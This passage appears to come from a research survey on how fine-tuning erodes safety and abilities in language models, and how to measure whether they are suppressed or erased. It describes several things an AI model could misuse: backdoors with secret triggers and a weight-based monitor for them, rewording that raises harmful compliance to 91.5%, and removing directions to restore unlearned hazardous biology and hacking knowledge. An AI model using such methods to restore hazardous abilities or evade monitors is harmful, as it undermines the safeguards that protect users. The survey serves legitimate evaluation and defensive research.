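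The size of the loss is harder to interpret because the paper describes both models as instruction-tuned but links to the versions without instruction tuning. If the team used those versions, the models had little safety training to lose, and the study mostly shows base models learning to answer whatever they are asked. The results on variation would still hold. GPT-4o-mini, which the team tuned through OpenAI's service, became safer, perhaps because OpenAI adds safeguards during or after tuning.

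A range of 9 points across five runs suggests a standard deviation of about 4. If a developer tries two training methods once each and both vary this much, a difference of up to about 11 points between them could easily be chance. This estimate is pessimistic because it comes from the noisiest case, but the usual error bars cover only the sampling of questions or answers, not the variation between training runs. In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026), which measured accuracy on a fixed benchmark, the variation between training runs was roughly twice as large as the sampling variation.

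Someone deciding whether to release a particular checkpoint needs to test it more than once, and to test again if they retrain it, even on the same data. They don't need to know how training with other seeds would have turned out.

*The Instability of Safety* (Larsen, 2025) measured how much a model's replies to the same request vary. Four assistants of 7 to 12 billion parameters each answered 876 harmful requests 20 times, at four temperatures. For 18% to 28% of the requests, depending on the model, the replies didn't all fall into the same category (refusal, partial help or full compliance). A single reply from Llama 3.1 8B matched the most common category for that request 92.5% of the time. Replies varied by far the most on requests for copyrighted text and hardly at all on requests about self-harm, so a test with many copyright requests will give noisier results than one about self-harm.

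Larsen recommends one reply per request at temperature 0, three at low temperatures, and ten when combining temperatures. These numbers are enough to find the most common response, but a release decision also depends on rare ones, because users can repeat a request. If a model complies with a harmful request 5% of the time, ten replies have a 40% chance of including a harmful one, and fifty have a 92% chance. It is therefore worth reporting both the share of harmful replies and the number of requests that produced at least one.

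The choice of judge also affects the measured harmfulness rate. Larsen's two judge models agreed on 89.1% of labels, but their kappa, which corrects for chance agreement and is 1 for perfect agreement, was only 0.62. Differences between tests can be much larger. *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (Xie, Huang and colleagues, 2026) reports a model that averaged 98.4% safe replies on three tests but gave harmful replies to 40% of requests on a fourth, which used a different judge. A harmfulness rate means little on its own, so the two models need to be scored on the same test by the same judge.

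### Safety of models tuned to reason

The thinking that a reasoning model writes before it answers could help it recognise a harmful request, but it could also help it fulfil one. Latif, Dailey and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs*, judged the reasoning and the final answer separately, because a model can write harmful instructions in its reasoning and then refuse. They followed OLMo 3 7B through its training as an ordinary assistant (Instruct) and as a reasoning model (Think). The table shows the share of unsafe final answers on two tests:

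| Checkpoint | SORRY-Bench | AILuminate |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 39.0% | 35.4% |
| Instruct, after SFT | 3.0% | 4.8% |
| Instruct, final | 3.9% | 9.8% |
| Think, after SFT | 8.9% | 13.8% |
| Think, final | 7.6% | 15.3% |

On AILuminate, the final Instruct model is much safer than the base model but gives twice as many unsafe answers as its SFT checkpoint. A comparison with the base model alone would miss that loss. The rise began with DPO, which increased the unsafe rate in both the Instruct and Think branches. The Think models were less safe than the Instruct models at the same stages, but their training data also differed, so reasoning may not be the cause.

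Qwen3 allows a cleaner comparison, because users can turn its thinking on or off without changing the weights. With thinking on, the share of unsafe final answers rose at all four sizes tested:

| Qwen3 size | Thinking off | Thinking on |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | 47.1% | 52.8% |
| 1.7B | 31.7% | 40.8% |
| 4B | 16.4% | 18.9% |
| 8B | 18.3% | 20.0% |

The increase for the 8B model was not quite statistically significant (p = 0.0535). When harmful reasoning also counted as unsafe, the unsafe rate rose by 5.2 to 13.4 points, and the evidence was strong at every model size. No training took place, so none of this is forgetting. But if a developer tests the original assistant with thinking off and the tuned model with thinking on, the difference will look like damage from training.

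Reasoning models aren't always less safe. *What Matters For Safety Alignment?* (2026) compared 32 models and found that the three safest were all reasoning models, two of them from OpenAI's gpt-oss family. It also warns that post-training and distillation may systematically weaken safety.

Long reasoning also complicates scoring. VibeThinker-3B, a small reasoning model, gave a final answer to only 63.8% of the AILuminate requests, and 18.3% of those answers were unsafe. Counting the missing answers as safe would lower the unsafe rate to 11.7%, but failing to reach an answer is not the same as refusing.

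Latif and colleagues also got noisy results when they tried to restore VibeThinker's safety. They tested the same checkpoints twice at temperature 0 with the same recorded settings. One retrained version's unsafe rate was 3.0 points above the original's in the first test and 5.5 points below it in the second. For their main results, they therefore collected eight replies to each of 200 requests. The unsafe rate was 15.4% for VibeThinker and about 10% for Qwen2.5-3B, the model it was built from.

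### Speech, images and actions

A model that stops refusing may still be able to tell which requests are harmful. Roh, Shejwalkar and Houmansadr (2026), in *Benign Fine-Tuning Breaks Safety Alignment in Audio LLMs*, argue that this happened in models that accept speech. They trained the models on harmless spoken questions, freezing the encoder, which turns sound into vectors, and tuning only the language model, which reads the vectors and replies. Training on a random three quarters of one dataset raised compliance with harmful spoken requests from 7.7% to 24.6% in Audio Flamingo 3, from 0.2% to 11.0% in Qwen2.5-Omni, and from 4.6% to 32.7% in Kimi-Audio. After training on a random half of the data, however, Kimi-Audio complied with only 2.9%.

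Since the encoder hadn't changed, Roh and colleagues conclude that the models still detected harm and had lost only the refusal. They also found that an internal signal associated with refusal had collapsed in the late layers of the two models they examined. But a frozen encoder only ensures that the language model receives the same vectors for the same sound, and the tuned language model may no longer recognise the request as harmful.

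A system prompt telling the models to refuse harmful requests provides better evidence. It reduced compliance on this test to between 0% and 0.6%, even in badly affected versions, so the models could evidently still refuse. To show that they could also still tell harmful requests from harmless ones, one would need to check that the prompt didn't make them refuse everything.

Tests should use the kinds of input that users will send. In *Narrow Fine-Tuning Erodes Safety Alignment in Vision-Language Agents*, Gulati and Raval (2026) trained a model that reads images on deliberately harmful data, so its loss of safety wasn't accidental. On a scale from 0 to 100, its replies scored 71 for misalignment on questions with images and 41 on text alone. The two sets of questions differed, which may explain part of the gap, but a text-only test would have made the model look much safer.

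For agents, which carry out tasks with tools, a rise in completed harmful tasks can have two causes. The agent may refuse less, or it may have become better at the job. Hahm, Min and colleagues (2025), in *Unintended Misalignment from Agentic Fine-Tuning*, trained assistants on harmless web tasks and tested them on harmless and harmful ones:

| Model | Stage | Harmless tasks completed | Harmful tasks completed | Harmful tasks refused |
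|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | Before | 2.4% | 23.8% | 31.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | After | 22.4% | 61.9% | 7.9% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | Before | 3.0% | 14.3% | 3.2% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | After | 7.3% | 57.1% | 12.7% |

After tuning, Qwen refused more often yet completed four times as many harmful tasks, so the increase must come from greater skill, or at least from a greater readiness to act. Llama refused less often, but it also completed 67% of the harmful tasks it didn't refuse, up from 35% before tuning. If its refusal rate hadn't changed, it would still have completed about 46% of all the harmful tasks, so more than half of its 38-point rise came from something other than lost refusals. The agent is more dangerous whatever the cause, but restoring the refusals wouldn't undo the whole increase.

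GPT-4o-mini also completed more harmful programming tasks after tuning, 42.0%, up from 30.1%. OpenAI's service may have protected the model in Fraser and colleagues' tests, but any such protection didn't prevent this increase.

An agent can also do harm that nobody asked for, and testing it on harmful requests won't detect this. *Filtering Harmful Actions Isn't Enough* (2026) found that tuning Llama 3.3 70B on harmless examples of tool use raised its rate of leaking information in simulated scenarios from 4.6% to 15.5%.

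### The safety tax

Safety training can in turn weaken reasoning. *Safety Tax* (Huang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) named this loss the "safety tax", and *SAVeR²* (2026) defines it as the drop in a model's reasoning score after safety training. Huang and colleagues followed a 32-billion-parameter Qwen assistant through reasoning training, which produced s1.1-32B, and then through two alternative kinds of safety training. One used short, direct refusals and the other used examples with long reasoning.

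| Stage | Average reasoning accuracy | Harmful answers |
|---|---|---|
| Original assistant | 40.8% | 16.7% |
| After reasoning training | 63.4% | 60.4% |
| Then safety training, short refusals | 32.5% | 0.8% |
| Then safety training, long reasoning | 56.3% | 30.8% |

Short refusals made the model very safe but left it worse at reasoning than the original assistant. One of the three tests in the averages, AIME 2024, has only 30 problems, but accuracy also fell from 91.6% to 48.8% on the 500 problems of MATH500.

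Huang and colleagues conclude that the trade-off between safety and reasoning seems unavoidable, at least when safety training follows reasoning training. Their results for two other models suggest that the size of the trade-off depends heavily on the model and the data. After safety training with long reasoning, a distilled DeepSeek model lost only 1 point on the science test GPQA, and its share of harmful answers fell from 50.7% to 42.1%. Another model, LIMO, lost 8 points and became no safer. *Beyond SFT* (2025) likewise found that both the safety gain and the loss of reasoning ability varied between safety datasets.

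Part of the cost may come from training on answers in an unfamiliar style. Xie and colleagues had s1.1-7B, a smaller version of the same reasoning model, rephrase the safety examples in its own words before training on them. These are its average accuracies on four reasoning tests, which started at 57.8%:

| Safety dataset | Original wording | Rephrased by the model |
|---|---|---|
| DirectRefusal | 18.5% | 48.7% |
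| STAR-1 | 40.7% | 44.1% |
| R1-ACT | 21.1% | 42.3% |

Average safety on three tests stayed above 96% with the rephrased data. This fits the earlier evidence that models forget less when they train on answers close to their own. But even the best of these models lost 9 points.

Xue and Mirzasoleiman (2025), in *LoRA is All You Need for Safety Alignment of Reasoning LLMs*, claim that safety tuning with low-rank adapters avoids most of the loss in reasoning ability. They reasoned that learning to refuse needs only a small change to the weights, while full tuning alters much more. Adapters of rank 1, the lowest possible, made three distilled DeepSeek models of 7 to 14 billion parameters about as safe as full tuning did. The models' reasoning stayed close to its original level, with slight drops in some cases, such as the 14B model's programming.

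The result is promising, but the title overstates it. The method did not work well when the starting model was an ordinary instruction-tuned assistant. The comparison also included checkpoints from ten training passes with adapters but only five with full tuning, so the adapters had more chances to produce a good combination of safety and reasoning.

### What to measure before and after tuning

Testing only harmful requests rewards a model for refusing everything. A useful comparison therefore has three parts: harmful requests, harmless requests that resemble them (such as how to kill a frozen computer process), and the tasks that users need done. Suppose a developer tunes an assistant in two ways:

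| | Original | Version A | Version B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests refused | 95% | 85% | 98% |
| Similar harmless requests refused | 10% | 4% | 40% |
| Ordinary tasks done correctly | 60% | 72% | 58% |

Version A scores best on the tasks but has lost some of its safety, while Version B scores best on harmful requests but now refuses many people it should help. *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (2026) notes that giving refusals more weight in safety training may reduce usefulness in this way. Hahm and colleagues saw an extreme case when they made their tuned Llama agent begin every reply with "I can't". The agent refused every harmful web task, but its success on harmless ones fell from 22.4% to 10.3%.

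Both models should receive the same prompts, with the same system prompt, temperature, thinking mode and token limit. If they need different chat templates, it helps to run at least one model with both templates. As in tests of knowledge, replies with no final answer should be counted separately.

As with lost knowledge, counting the replies that changed is better than comparing the two averages. If 30 of 440 replies change from refusal to compliance and only 10 change the other way, McNemar's test gives a p-value of about 0.002, so the loss is probably real, even though the average has moved by less than 5 points. Results for each type of harm also matter, because a serious loss in one type may barely change the average. SORRY-Bench has only ten requests per category, so one changed reply moves a category's score by 10 points. A developer who is worried about fraud or malware will need more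 requests of that kind.

Testing only with requests in their original wording may also make a model look safer than it is. Latif and colleagues found that Qwen2.5-1.5B helped with 13.1% of harmful requests as first written, but with 91.5% when they reworded them in the most effective of 20 styles. A tuned model could refuse the original requests and still have become easier to persuade, so the comparison should include some reworded ones.

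Finally, replies that count as compliant can differ in how harmful they are. When Fraser and colleagues asked two tuned models for insults to use at a family dinner, the judge marked both as having helped, although Mistral had written a list of insults and Llama had made a harmless remark about the economy. Reading the replies that changed, or rating how harmful they are, will catch cases like this.

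## Telling erased abilities from suppressed ones

When a tuned model fails a test that the reference model passed, the score doesn't show whether the ability was erased or only suppressed. A developer can restore a suppressed ability with a better prompt or a little training, but has to teach an erased one again. If safety training only suppressed a dangerous ability, anyone who can tune the model may be able to restore it.

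According to the influential superficial alignment hypothesis, a model's "knowledge and capabilities are learned almost entirely during pre-training", and later training mainly teaches it which format to use with people. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues, 2026) quotes this wording from the original 2023 statement. If the hypothesis is right, post-training changes which abilities a model shows far more than which ones it has, so an ability that seems lost is probably suppressed.

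### Four tests, from cheapest to most expensive

| Test | What success proves | What failure leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Change the prompt | The tuned weights can still produce the ability, unless the prompt gave the answer away | Another prompt might work |
| Probe the activations | A simple classifier can read the information, though the model may not use it | The model may encode it in another form or place |
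| Retrain briefly on a few examples | The ability was cheap to restore, if a model that never had it learns much more slowly | More training, or different examples, might work |
| Swap layers or activations with the reference model | The swapped part is enough to carry the difference between the models | Several parts may matter jointly, or the combination may not work properly |

Changing the prompt requires no access to the model's weights or activations. Probing requires the activations, and retraining requires the weights. Swapping parts between the two models requires the weights of both, and their layers are compatible only if the models share an architecture and a common ancestor.

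Retraining is the easiest of these to misread, because it can teach the ability anew. Kodama, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Empirical Unlearning with Combinatorial Interpretability*, studied this in two-layer networks so small that the weights show which facts they store. Each "fact" was a logical clause, such as four particular inputs all being on. The team removed one clause from each network in one of three ways. Gradient ascent trains the network to get the clause wrong. The task-vector method trains a copy on the clause and subtracts the resulting change in weights. Both left the stored clause almost intact. Distillation, which trains a student network to imitate the original on data without the clause, left no trace of it. The table shows how many passes through the data each network took to recognise the clause 80% of the time:

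| Removal method | Retrained on the missing clause | Retrained only on other clauses |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 7 | 37, in 46% of runs |
| Task vector | 10 | 14, in 83% of runs |
| Distillation | 17 | Never |

The distilled network is in effect a model that never had the ability, and it still learned the clause in 17 passes. Without the other networks for comparison, that might have looked like a quick recovery. The other networks learned the clause faster, and it often came back after they were trained on data that didn't contain it, which is evidence that they had kept something.

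### Spurious forgetting

For factual knowledge, there is a simple way to keep retraining from teaching the model the answers. In *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models*, Zheng, Cai and colleagues (2025) pretrained a model on statements about 100,000 invented people and taught it to answer questions about them. They then trained it on 20,000 new people. Within 150 steps, its accuracy on the original people fell from nearly 100% to about 10%.

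The team then retrained checkpoints on questions about half of the original people and tested them on the other half. Nothing in the retraining data could reveal the birthday of a person in the test half, yet accuracy returned to nearly 100% for the checkpoint at step 150, and to 96% for the one at the end of training. So almost all the facts had survived, and the model had lost the habit of using them to answer this kind of question. Zheng and colleagues call this spurious forgetting. (Recovery wasn't especially cheap here, since half of the original people means 50,000.)

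They report a similar result for safety. Ten training examples that recast Llama 2 7B Chat as an obedient agent cut its safety score on a set of harmful requests from 100% to 0%, and ten examples of refusals brought it back to about 99%. This is weaker evidence because the experiment had no control. Refusing everything harmful is easy to learn, so the base version of Llama 2, which never had safety training, might have reached a similar score from the same ten refusals.

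Freezing the bottom layers during training on new people helped prevent the loss, raising accuracy from 11% to 44%. The best other method that needed no old data reached 22%.

Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026), in *When Forgetting Is Not Catastrophic*, found that such forgetting can partly reverse without any old data. They split the possible answers, such as cities and employers, into two halves. The model first learned facts about two groups of people, with group A's answers drawn from one half and group B's from the other. They then trained it on facts about new people whose answers all came from B's half. Recall of A's facts collapsed, partly recovered as the model learned the new facts, and later declined slowly and permanently. When the new answers came from both halves, recall of A's facts showed only the slow decline.

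Their explanation treats each fact as a key that the model uses to look up an answer:

$$k_i = \sqrt{\alpha}\,\mu + \sqrt{1-\alpha}\,e_i$$

The vector $\mu$ is what all the keys share, such as the wording "The hometown of … is", and $e_i$ is specific to the fact. While the model trains on new facts, the internal state $h_a$ for an old fact moves at roughly

$$\dot{h}_a = -\alpha\,\bar{\delta}$$

where $\bar{\delta}$ is the average error gradient over the new facts. This movement is the same for every old fact. All of them shift together towards the new answers, which hides the facts of A, but the differences between them survive. A normalization layer keeps the overall size of each state fixed, so a large shift leaves less room for the part that identifies a particular fact. Once the model has learned the new facts individually, the shift makes its predictions worse, and training withdraws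 it. Smaller changes specific to each fact keep accumulating, and these cause the permanent decline.

The team confirmed this by subtracting the shared shift from the outputs of a small transformer, which eliminated the collapse. They also tested OLMo 2 1B on real facts it had known. Recall of these facts recovered after training on invented people with randomly assigned details, but not after training on real products and their manufacturers, even once the model knew every new fact. Most of the old facts that seemed erased came back when the team removed the single strongest direction from the change in each weight matrix, while removing a random direction of the same size had no effect. The edit uses no old data, so it can't have retaught the model those facts. It also lowered recall of the new facts, and the result so far covers only one small pretrained model.

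### A reasoning model restored by a few updates

Skills can be suppressed too. Sheikh (2026), in *Fine Until Fine-Tuned*, trained Qwen3.5-9B-Base on its own correct solutions to mathematics problems. A "drilled" model saw 579 solutions about eight times each, and a "once-trained" model saw 4,480 solutions once. A third model practised the drilled model's problems equally often but saw a fresh solution each time. All three then had further training that didn't involve solving mathematics problems. These are their scores on held-out problems:

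| Model | Before further training | One pass of instructions | 20 harsh updates, instructions | 20 harsh updates, bare answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drilled | 95.4% | 86.0% | 59.3% | 22.5% |
| Once-trained | 94.6% | 94.8% | 94.7% | 94.8% |
| Fresh solutions | 94.6% | 95.0% | 94.9% | 94.2% |

The "harsh" updates used three times the learning rate. Repeating the same texts had made the drilled model's reasoning fragile, but this wasn't detectable from its score before the further training. Its forward KL divergence from the base model was unusually high, but another model with three quarters of that divergence was not harmed.

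The once-trained model scored 94.7% after the harsh instruction training only because Sheikh used a prompt that opens the model's reasoning block for it. Without the prompt, none of the models tested after that stage started to reason, and each solved about a third of the problems or fewer. The drilled model stayed at 59.3% even with the prompt. Adding "Wait" whenever the drilled model stopped too early recovered 41% of its extra loss compared with the once-trained model, but the same step recovered only 6.5% after training on bare answers. Sheikh had decided in advance to count a result like this as lost competence.

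Retraining showed this conclusion was wrong. One update on 32 worked solutions to new problems raised the drilled model from 59.3% to 84.7%, and five updates closed 98% of the gap to the once-trained model. The same retraining barely changed the once-trained model.

The base model already solved 94.7% of such problems, so Sheikh had no control model that had never been able to solve them. Sheikh instead retrained the drilled model on reasoned answers to everyday chat prompts, which contained almost no mathematics. Twenty updates again closed 98% of the gap, so the retraining can't have worked by teaching mathematics. However, all the training used low-rank adapters, which leave the original weights unchanged, and full fine-tuning might do damage that is harder to undo.

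### Suppression is fast and erasure is slow

*Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-Tuning of Language Models* (Luo, Lee and colleagues, 2026) examines how long an ability stays suppressed before further training erases it. It follows both processes in an artificial language whose rules are completely known. (A different team wrote *RL Forgets!*.) Each sentence starts as a single symbol. In each of four rounds, rules replace every symbol with a pair, producing the 16 tokens the model sees. The main experiment used 24 symbols, each with six interchangeable rules that work like synonyms, allowing about 11 trillion sentences.

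The team pretrained a transformer with 12.6 million parameters on this language. They then deleted three of each symbol's six rules and continued training on sentences that used only the other three. The training did not explicitly penalize using the deleted rules.

To measure generation, they let the model write sentences and counted how often it used a deleted rule. This share started near one half. To measure representation, they took a sentence $x$, replaced one of its kept rules with a deleted synonym to get $Rx$, and compared the activations:

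$$q^R = \frac{1}{d}\,E\left[\hat{h}(x)\cdot\hat{h}(Rx)\right]$$

Here $\hat{h}$ is the standardised vector of $d$ activations from which the model predicts the last token. A value near 1 means the model still treats the deleted rule as a synonym of the kept one. Another test measured how well the model predicted the end of a sentence when the earlier part used deleted rules, which shows whether it can still use those rules.

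The model soon almost stopped generating with deleted rules, first those that produce the final tokens and last the one that starts the sentence. The time this took at level $\ell$ was proportional to $m^{\ell/2}$, where $m$ is the number of rules kept per symbol, so with three rules kept, the top level took about five times as long as the bottom one. But $q^R$ stayed close to 1, and the model kept interpreting deleted rules correctly, until it had trained for orders of magnitude more steps.

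In between, prompting didn't bring the deleted rules back. When the team gave the model half a sentence that used them, it understood the context but finished it almost entirely with the rules that had been kept. A developer who relied on a prompt like this would wrongly conclude that the model had lost the deleted rules.

The two processes also depend differently on the learning rate $\eta$. Adam, the training algorithm they used, makes each update roughly as large as the learning rate. If successive updates push a weight in the same direction, it moves a distance of about $\eta t$ in $t$ steps. If the updates are noise, they partly cancel, and it moves only about $\eta\sqrt{t}$. Suppression follows a consistent push and the loss of representations follows noise, so

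$$t_{suppress} \propto \frac{1}{\eta}, \qquad t_{erase} \propto \frac{1}{\eta^2}$$

Suppose suppression takes 1,000 steps and erasure takes 100,000. Halving the learning rate doubles the time to suppression, to 2,000 steps, and quadruples the time to erasure, to 400,000. A developer who stops as soon as the new behaviour is in place would then have trained for 0.5% of the time erasure takes, instead of 1%. The measurements fitted both scaling rules at three learning rates spanning a factor of ten.

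The team also changed the loss so that it stopped pushing down tokens that were already very unlikely. The representations still decayed on the same schedule, which supports the explanation that noise erodes them. A strong enough pull towards the pretrained weights prevented the decay without slowing suppression. Ordinary weight decay, which pulls the weights towards zero, could make the representations decay faster.

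Slow relearning doesn't prove that an ability is erased, although the evidence for this comes from a single training run in the study. The longer the model had trained without the deleted rules, the longer it took to relearn them, even while their meaning could still be recovered almost perfectly with probes. Further training had made the rules less and less probable, and undoing that took more steps. At the bottom level, relearning always took longer than learning from scratch.

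Luo and colleagues then repeated the test with natural language. They trained a model with 34 million parameters on documents that switched at random between English and French from one sentence to the next, then continued training it on English only. The model stopped writing French long before step 100. Its activations only began to lose the difference between coherent French sentences and shuffled versions of them after about step 100, when French context also became less useful for predicting English.

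The model recovered French almost immediately when it was retrained on English and French from step 100. When it was retrained from step 1,000, it took nearly as long as a control model that had seen only English. The control learned French faster than an untrained network because the two languages have much in common. If the team had used only an untrained network for comparison, some of this benefit from knowing English would have looked like retained knowledge of French.

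The results for English and Turkish were similar. In two Qwen coding models (0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters) that the team trained to use particular formatting, the separation appeared only in some cases. The rule that erasure time grows with the inverse square of the learning rate comes only from the artificial language.

### Answers that misread what the model represents

Luo and colleagues could check that their model used the information it represented. In an ordinary language model, a probe may find the right answer in the activations even when the model gives the wrong one. In *Represented but misread*, Laubrock (2026) looked for such cases in six base models of 4 to 12 billion parameters and their post-trained versions.

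The models had to judge whether German texts came from a person or an AI. For each text, Laubrock measured how strongly the model preferred the answer "AI" to "human" and computed its sensitivity as

$$d' = \sqrt{2}\,z(\mathrm{AUC})$$

AUC (also called AUROC) is here the probability that a random AI text gets a higher "AI" score than a random human text, and $z$ converts that probability into standard deviations of a normal curve. A $d'$ of 0 is chance level, and a $d'$ of 1 corresponds to an AUC of about 0.76. A negative $d'$ means that the model tends to give human texts higher "AI" scores than AI texts. A general tendency to answer "human" doesn't affect $d'$, because it shifts all the scores together.

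Post-training lowered the sensitivity of the answers by an average of 0.34 (95% confidence interval 0.11 to 0.56). A drop of that size would take a model from chance level to an AUC of about 0.41. Probes still detected authorship well, with median sensitivities of 1.35 on short chat messages, 2.66 on newspaper segments and 3.70 on textbook summaries.

Most of the base models weren't good at the task either, so a lost ability doesn't fully explain the poor results. All six base models were below chance on the chat messages. The clearest loss was in Gemma 3 12B, whose sensitivity on the textbook summaries fell from 1.64 to 0.68. On the chat messages, a classifier that simply counted words reached 1.73, better than the typical probe. The information was in the text, so finding it in the activations doesn't show that the model had ever learned to recognise AI writing.

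To find where the change occurred, Laubrock used stitching, which joins the lower layers of one checkpoint to the upper layers of another. For Apertus 1.5 8B, the sensitivity on textbook summaries was 0.43 in the base model and −0.04 after SFT. It was 0.59 when the first 8 of the 32 layers came from the base model and the rest from the SFT model, and −0.50 with the reverse combination. So the early layers were enough to produce the difference, although both hybrids fell outside the range of the two original models, which means stitching evidently had effects of its own. The early layers also accounted for the change in OLMo 2 7B.

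Activation patching, which swaps activations between the models at selected positions, located the difference more precisely. At layer 16, swapping the activations for the text itself had no effect on either model, but swapping those for the question and answer cue after the text transferred the whole difference. So by the middle of the network, the difference was in how the model used the text to answer the question.

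On another task, post-training improved the answers. The models judged negated statements such as "The city of Bokaro is not in China." These are the sensitivities, where 4.54 is the highest possible value:

| Model | Probe, base | Answers, base | Answers, post-trained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus 1.5 8B | 4.54 | −0.88 | 4.54 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 4.54 | 0.80 | 3.10 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 4.54 | 0.06 | 3.46 |
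| Gemma 3 12B | 4.54 | 1.97 | 4.54 |
| Qwen3 8B | 4.54 | 4.54 | 4.54 |
| OLMo 3 7B Think | 4.54 | 4.54 | 3.80 |

Every base model represented the truth of these statements perfectly, but only Qwen3 and OLMo 3 answered accordingly. (The two Gemma base models seldom answered "True" or "False", so their figures are less certain.) Post-training corrected the other four models' answers, but it also changed their representations. In OLMo 2, copying only the statement's layer-12 activations from the SFT model into the base model produced 82% of the improvement. SFT must therefore have changed how OLMo 2 represents a negated statement, as well as how it reads out the answer.

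Laubrock also tested whether a little training could correct the judgments of authorship, by training the OLMo 2 base model on 20,000 ordinary conversations and about 2,000 news texts labelled as human or AI. On the newspaper segments, the model's sensitivity was 2.18 with correct labels and −0.06 in a control with random labels. On the chat messages, it was −0.58 with correct labels and −0.21 with random ones, because features typical of AI news are more typical of human chat than of AI chat.

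A model could learn to spot AI news from scratch, so the gain alone doesn't prove that the ability was there before. But the retrained model's answers on individual chat messages correlated at 0.68 with a news probe fitted to the base model, and only at 0.32 and 0.43 with two classifiers based on short sequences of words or characters. The retrained model had apparently learned to use features that the base model already represented.

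### Does post-training mostly change access?

The superficial alignment hypothesis is hard to test as long as "knowledge" and "format" stay vague. Critics have pointed out that on many tasks, models keep improving with far more tuning than a change of format should require. Vergara-Browne and colleagues therefore restate it in terms of program length:

$$C(T_\delta \mid \theta) = \min_P \{\mathrm{len}(P) : \mathrm{score}_T(P_\theta) \geq \delta\}$$

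This is the length of the shortest program $P$ that scores $\delta$ on task $T$ when it can use a model with weights $\theta$. The program includes any prompt, training examples or adapter weights it needs. The hypothesis is then that short programs are enough for many difficult tasks when they can use a pretrained model.

In tests on mathematics, translation and following instructions, a program of 151 kilobytes was enough for strong performance on some tasks. Getting the best performance out of a pretrained model typically took programs of megabytes to gigabytes, while post-trained models reached the same level with programs several orders of magnitude shorter. This supports the view that post-training makes existing abilities easier to reach. But a program of several gigabytes has room for a lot of new information, so the result doesn't show that the pretrained model already had everything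 it needed.

The same measure could quantify forgetting. An ability is suppressed if tuning lengthens the shortest program for the old task by only a few kilobytes, and erased if the program becomes as long as it would be without the model. In practice, researchers can find programs that work but can't prove that no shorter one exists, so a failed search can't establish erasure.

On current evidence, ordinary post-training probably suppresses more than it erases, at least early on. But in several of these studies, part of the loss was permanent. Zheng and colleagues' model didn't recover about 4% of its facts, Palit and colleagues saw a slow decline that never reversed, and the small bilingual model had lost most of its advantage in French by step 1,000.

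The cleanest experiments also used small models and synthetic data that the models had learned almost perfectly. Many real facts appear only a few times in a large model's training data, and those may disappear sooner. *Two Timescales of Forgetting* covers only supervised fine-tuning, so its schedule of forgetting may not apply to reinforcement learning.

Zheng and colleagues' method would also work on real facts, such as the geographical areas that Gemma 3 27B recalled better before instruction tuning. A developer could retrain the tuned model on half of the areas the base model knew and test it on the other half. Areas the base model never knew can serve as the control. If recall improves much more for the known areas than for the unknown ones, the tuned model had kept at least some of those facts.

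## Comparing the weights

The difference between two models' weights includes every change that training made, even to abilities that no benchmark covers. But the total size of this difference predicted forgetting poorly in the toy experiment in *RL's Razor*, so most methods break the difference into simpler parts and look for the ones that matter.

### Why the largest change may not be the important one

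Each weight matrix $W$ in a model multiplies a vector of activations $a$. After tuning, the same activations give an output that differs by $\Delta W a$, where $\Delta W = W_{post} - W_{base}$. Singular value decomposition (SVD) writes this matrix as a sum:

$$\Delta W = \sum_i \sigma_i\, u_i v_i^\top$$

Each term responds to one pattern in the input, $v_i$, and adds one pattern, $u_i$, to the output. The singular value $\sigma_i$ is the strength of that response, and the terms run from the strongest to the weakest. Suppose

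$$\Delta W = \begin{pmatrix} 3 & 0 \\ 0 & 0.1 \end{pmatrix}$$

The singular values are 3 and 0.1, and the first direction accounts for $9/9.01$, or 99.9%, of the squared change. Suppose the first output affects only the style of the reply, while the model refuses a request whenever the second output is negative. For one harmful request, the second activation is 1 and the second output was −0.05 before tuning. Tuning adds 0.1, which raises the output to 0.05, so the model complies. A summary of only the largest direction would leave out the 0.1% of the squared change that caused the model to stop refusing.

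### Finding added behaviour in the largest directions

In *Watch the Weights*, Zhong and Raghunathan (2025) use the largest directions to monitor a tuned model without knowing its training data. They take the top 20 output directions $u_i$ from each of two matrices in every layer, the last in the attention block and the last in the feed-forward block. They run ordinary conversations through the model and record how closely the activations align with each direction. The monitor flags any later input that falls outside the range seen so far, then widens the range to include it. The $n$th harmless input sets a new high or low for a given direction with probability $2/n$, so with $t$ directions the false-alarm rate is at most about $2t/n$.

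They tested this on models with backdoors, hidden behaviours that a secret trigger switches on. In eight of nine setups, the monitor flagged 93% to 100% of completions with the trigger and raised false alarms on less than 1% of ordinary inputs. In the ninth, it flagged only 67%, probably because the trigger words, which included "2024" and "OpenAI", also appeared in the ordinary conversations. Other trigger words gave a much better result.

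A backdoor is something training added. The nearest thing to a test on losses used three published models whose developers had deliberately made them forget a topic or stop producing harmful content:

| Model | Target of the unlearning | Completions flagged | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| WHP | Harry Potter | 91.0% | 1.8% |
| Zephyr-RMU | Hazardous biology and hacking | 36.2% | 0.7% |
| Circuit Breaker | Harmful content | 95.4% | 0.9% |

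Removing the flagged directions from the activations also restored 77% of Zephyr-RMU's original performance on the biology test and 39% on the hacking test, so at least some of the knowledge that seemed lost was only suppressed. The Harry Potter model was the hardest to restore.

Deliberate unlearning is a favourable case for this comparison, though, because the training targets a topic and so produces a strong change tied to it. Accidental forgetting has no such target, so if a model tuned on contracts loses some of its Portuguese, there is no particular reason for any large direction in the weight difference to respond to Portuguese.

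Zhong and Raghunathan also audited three released assistants by having GPT-5.1 describe the conversations that aligned most and least with each direction. In Qwen 2.5 7B, 26 directions involved emoji, compared with one or two in OLMo 7B and Llama 3.1 8B. Qwen did use emoji far more often, in half of the replies where they would be appropriate. This audit, too, tested what tuning had added.

Some large directions in the weight difference have little to do with the particular tuning. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) scored every token in the vocabulary by how strongly the weight difference acts on it. The scores from two unrelated, clean fine-tunes of the same base model had a correlation of 0.78. A direction therefore needs to stand out against several harmless fine-tunes of the same model. Without that comparison, the method recovered no triggers.

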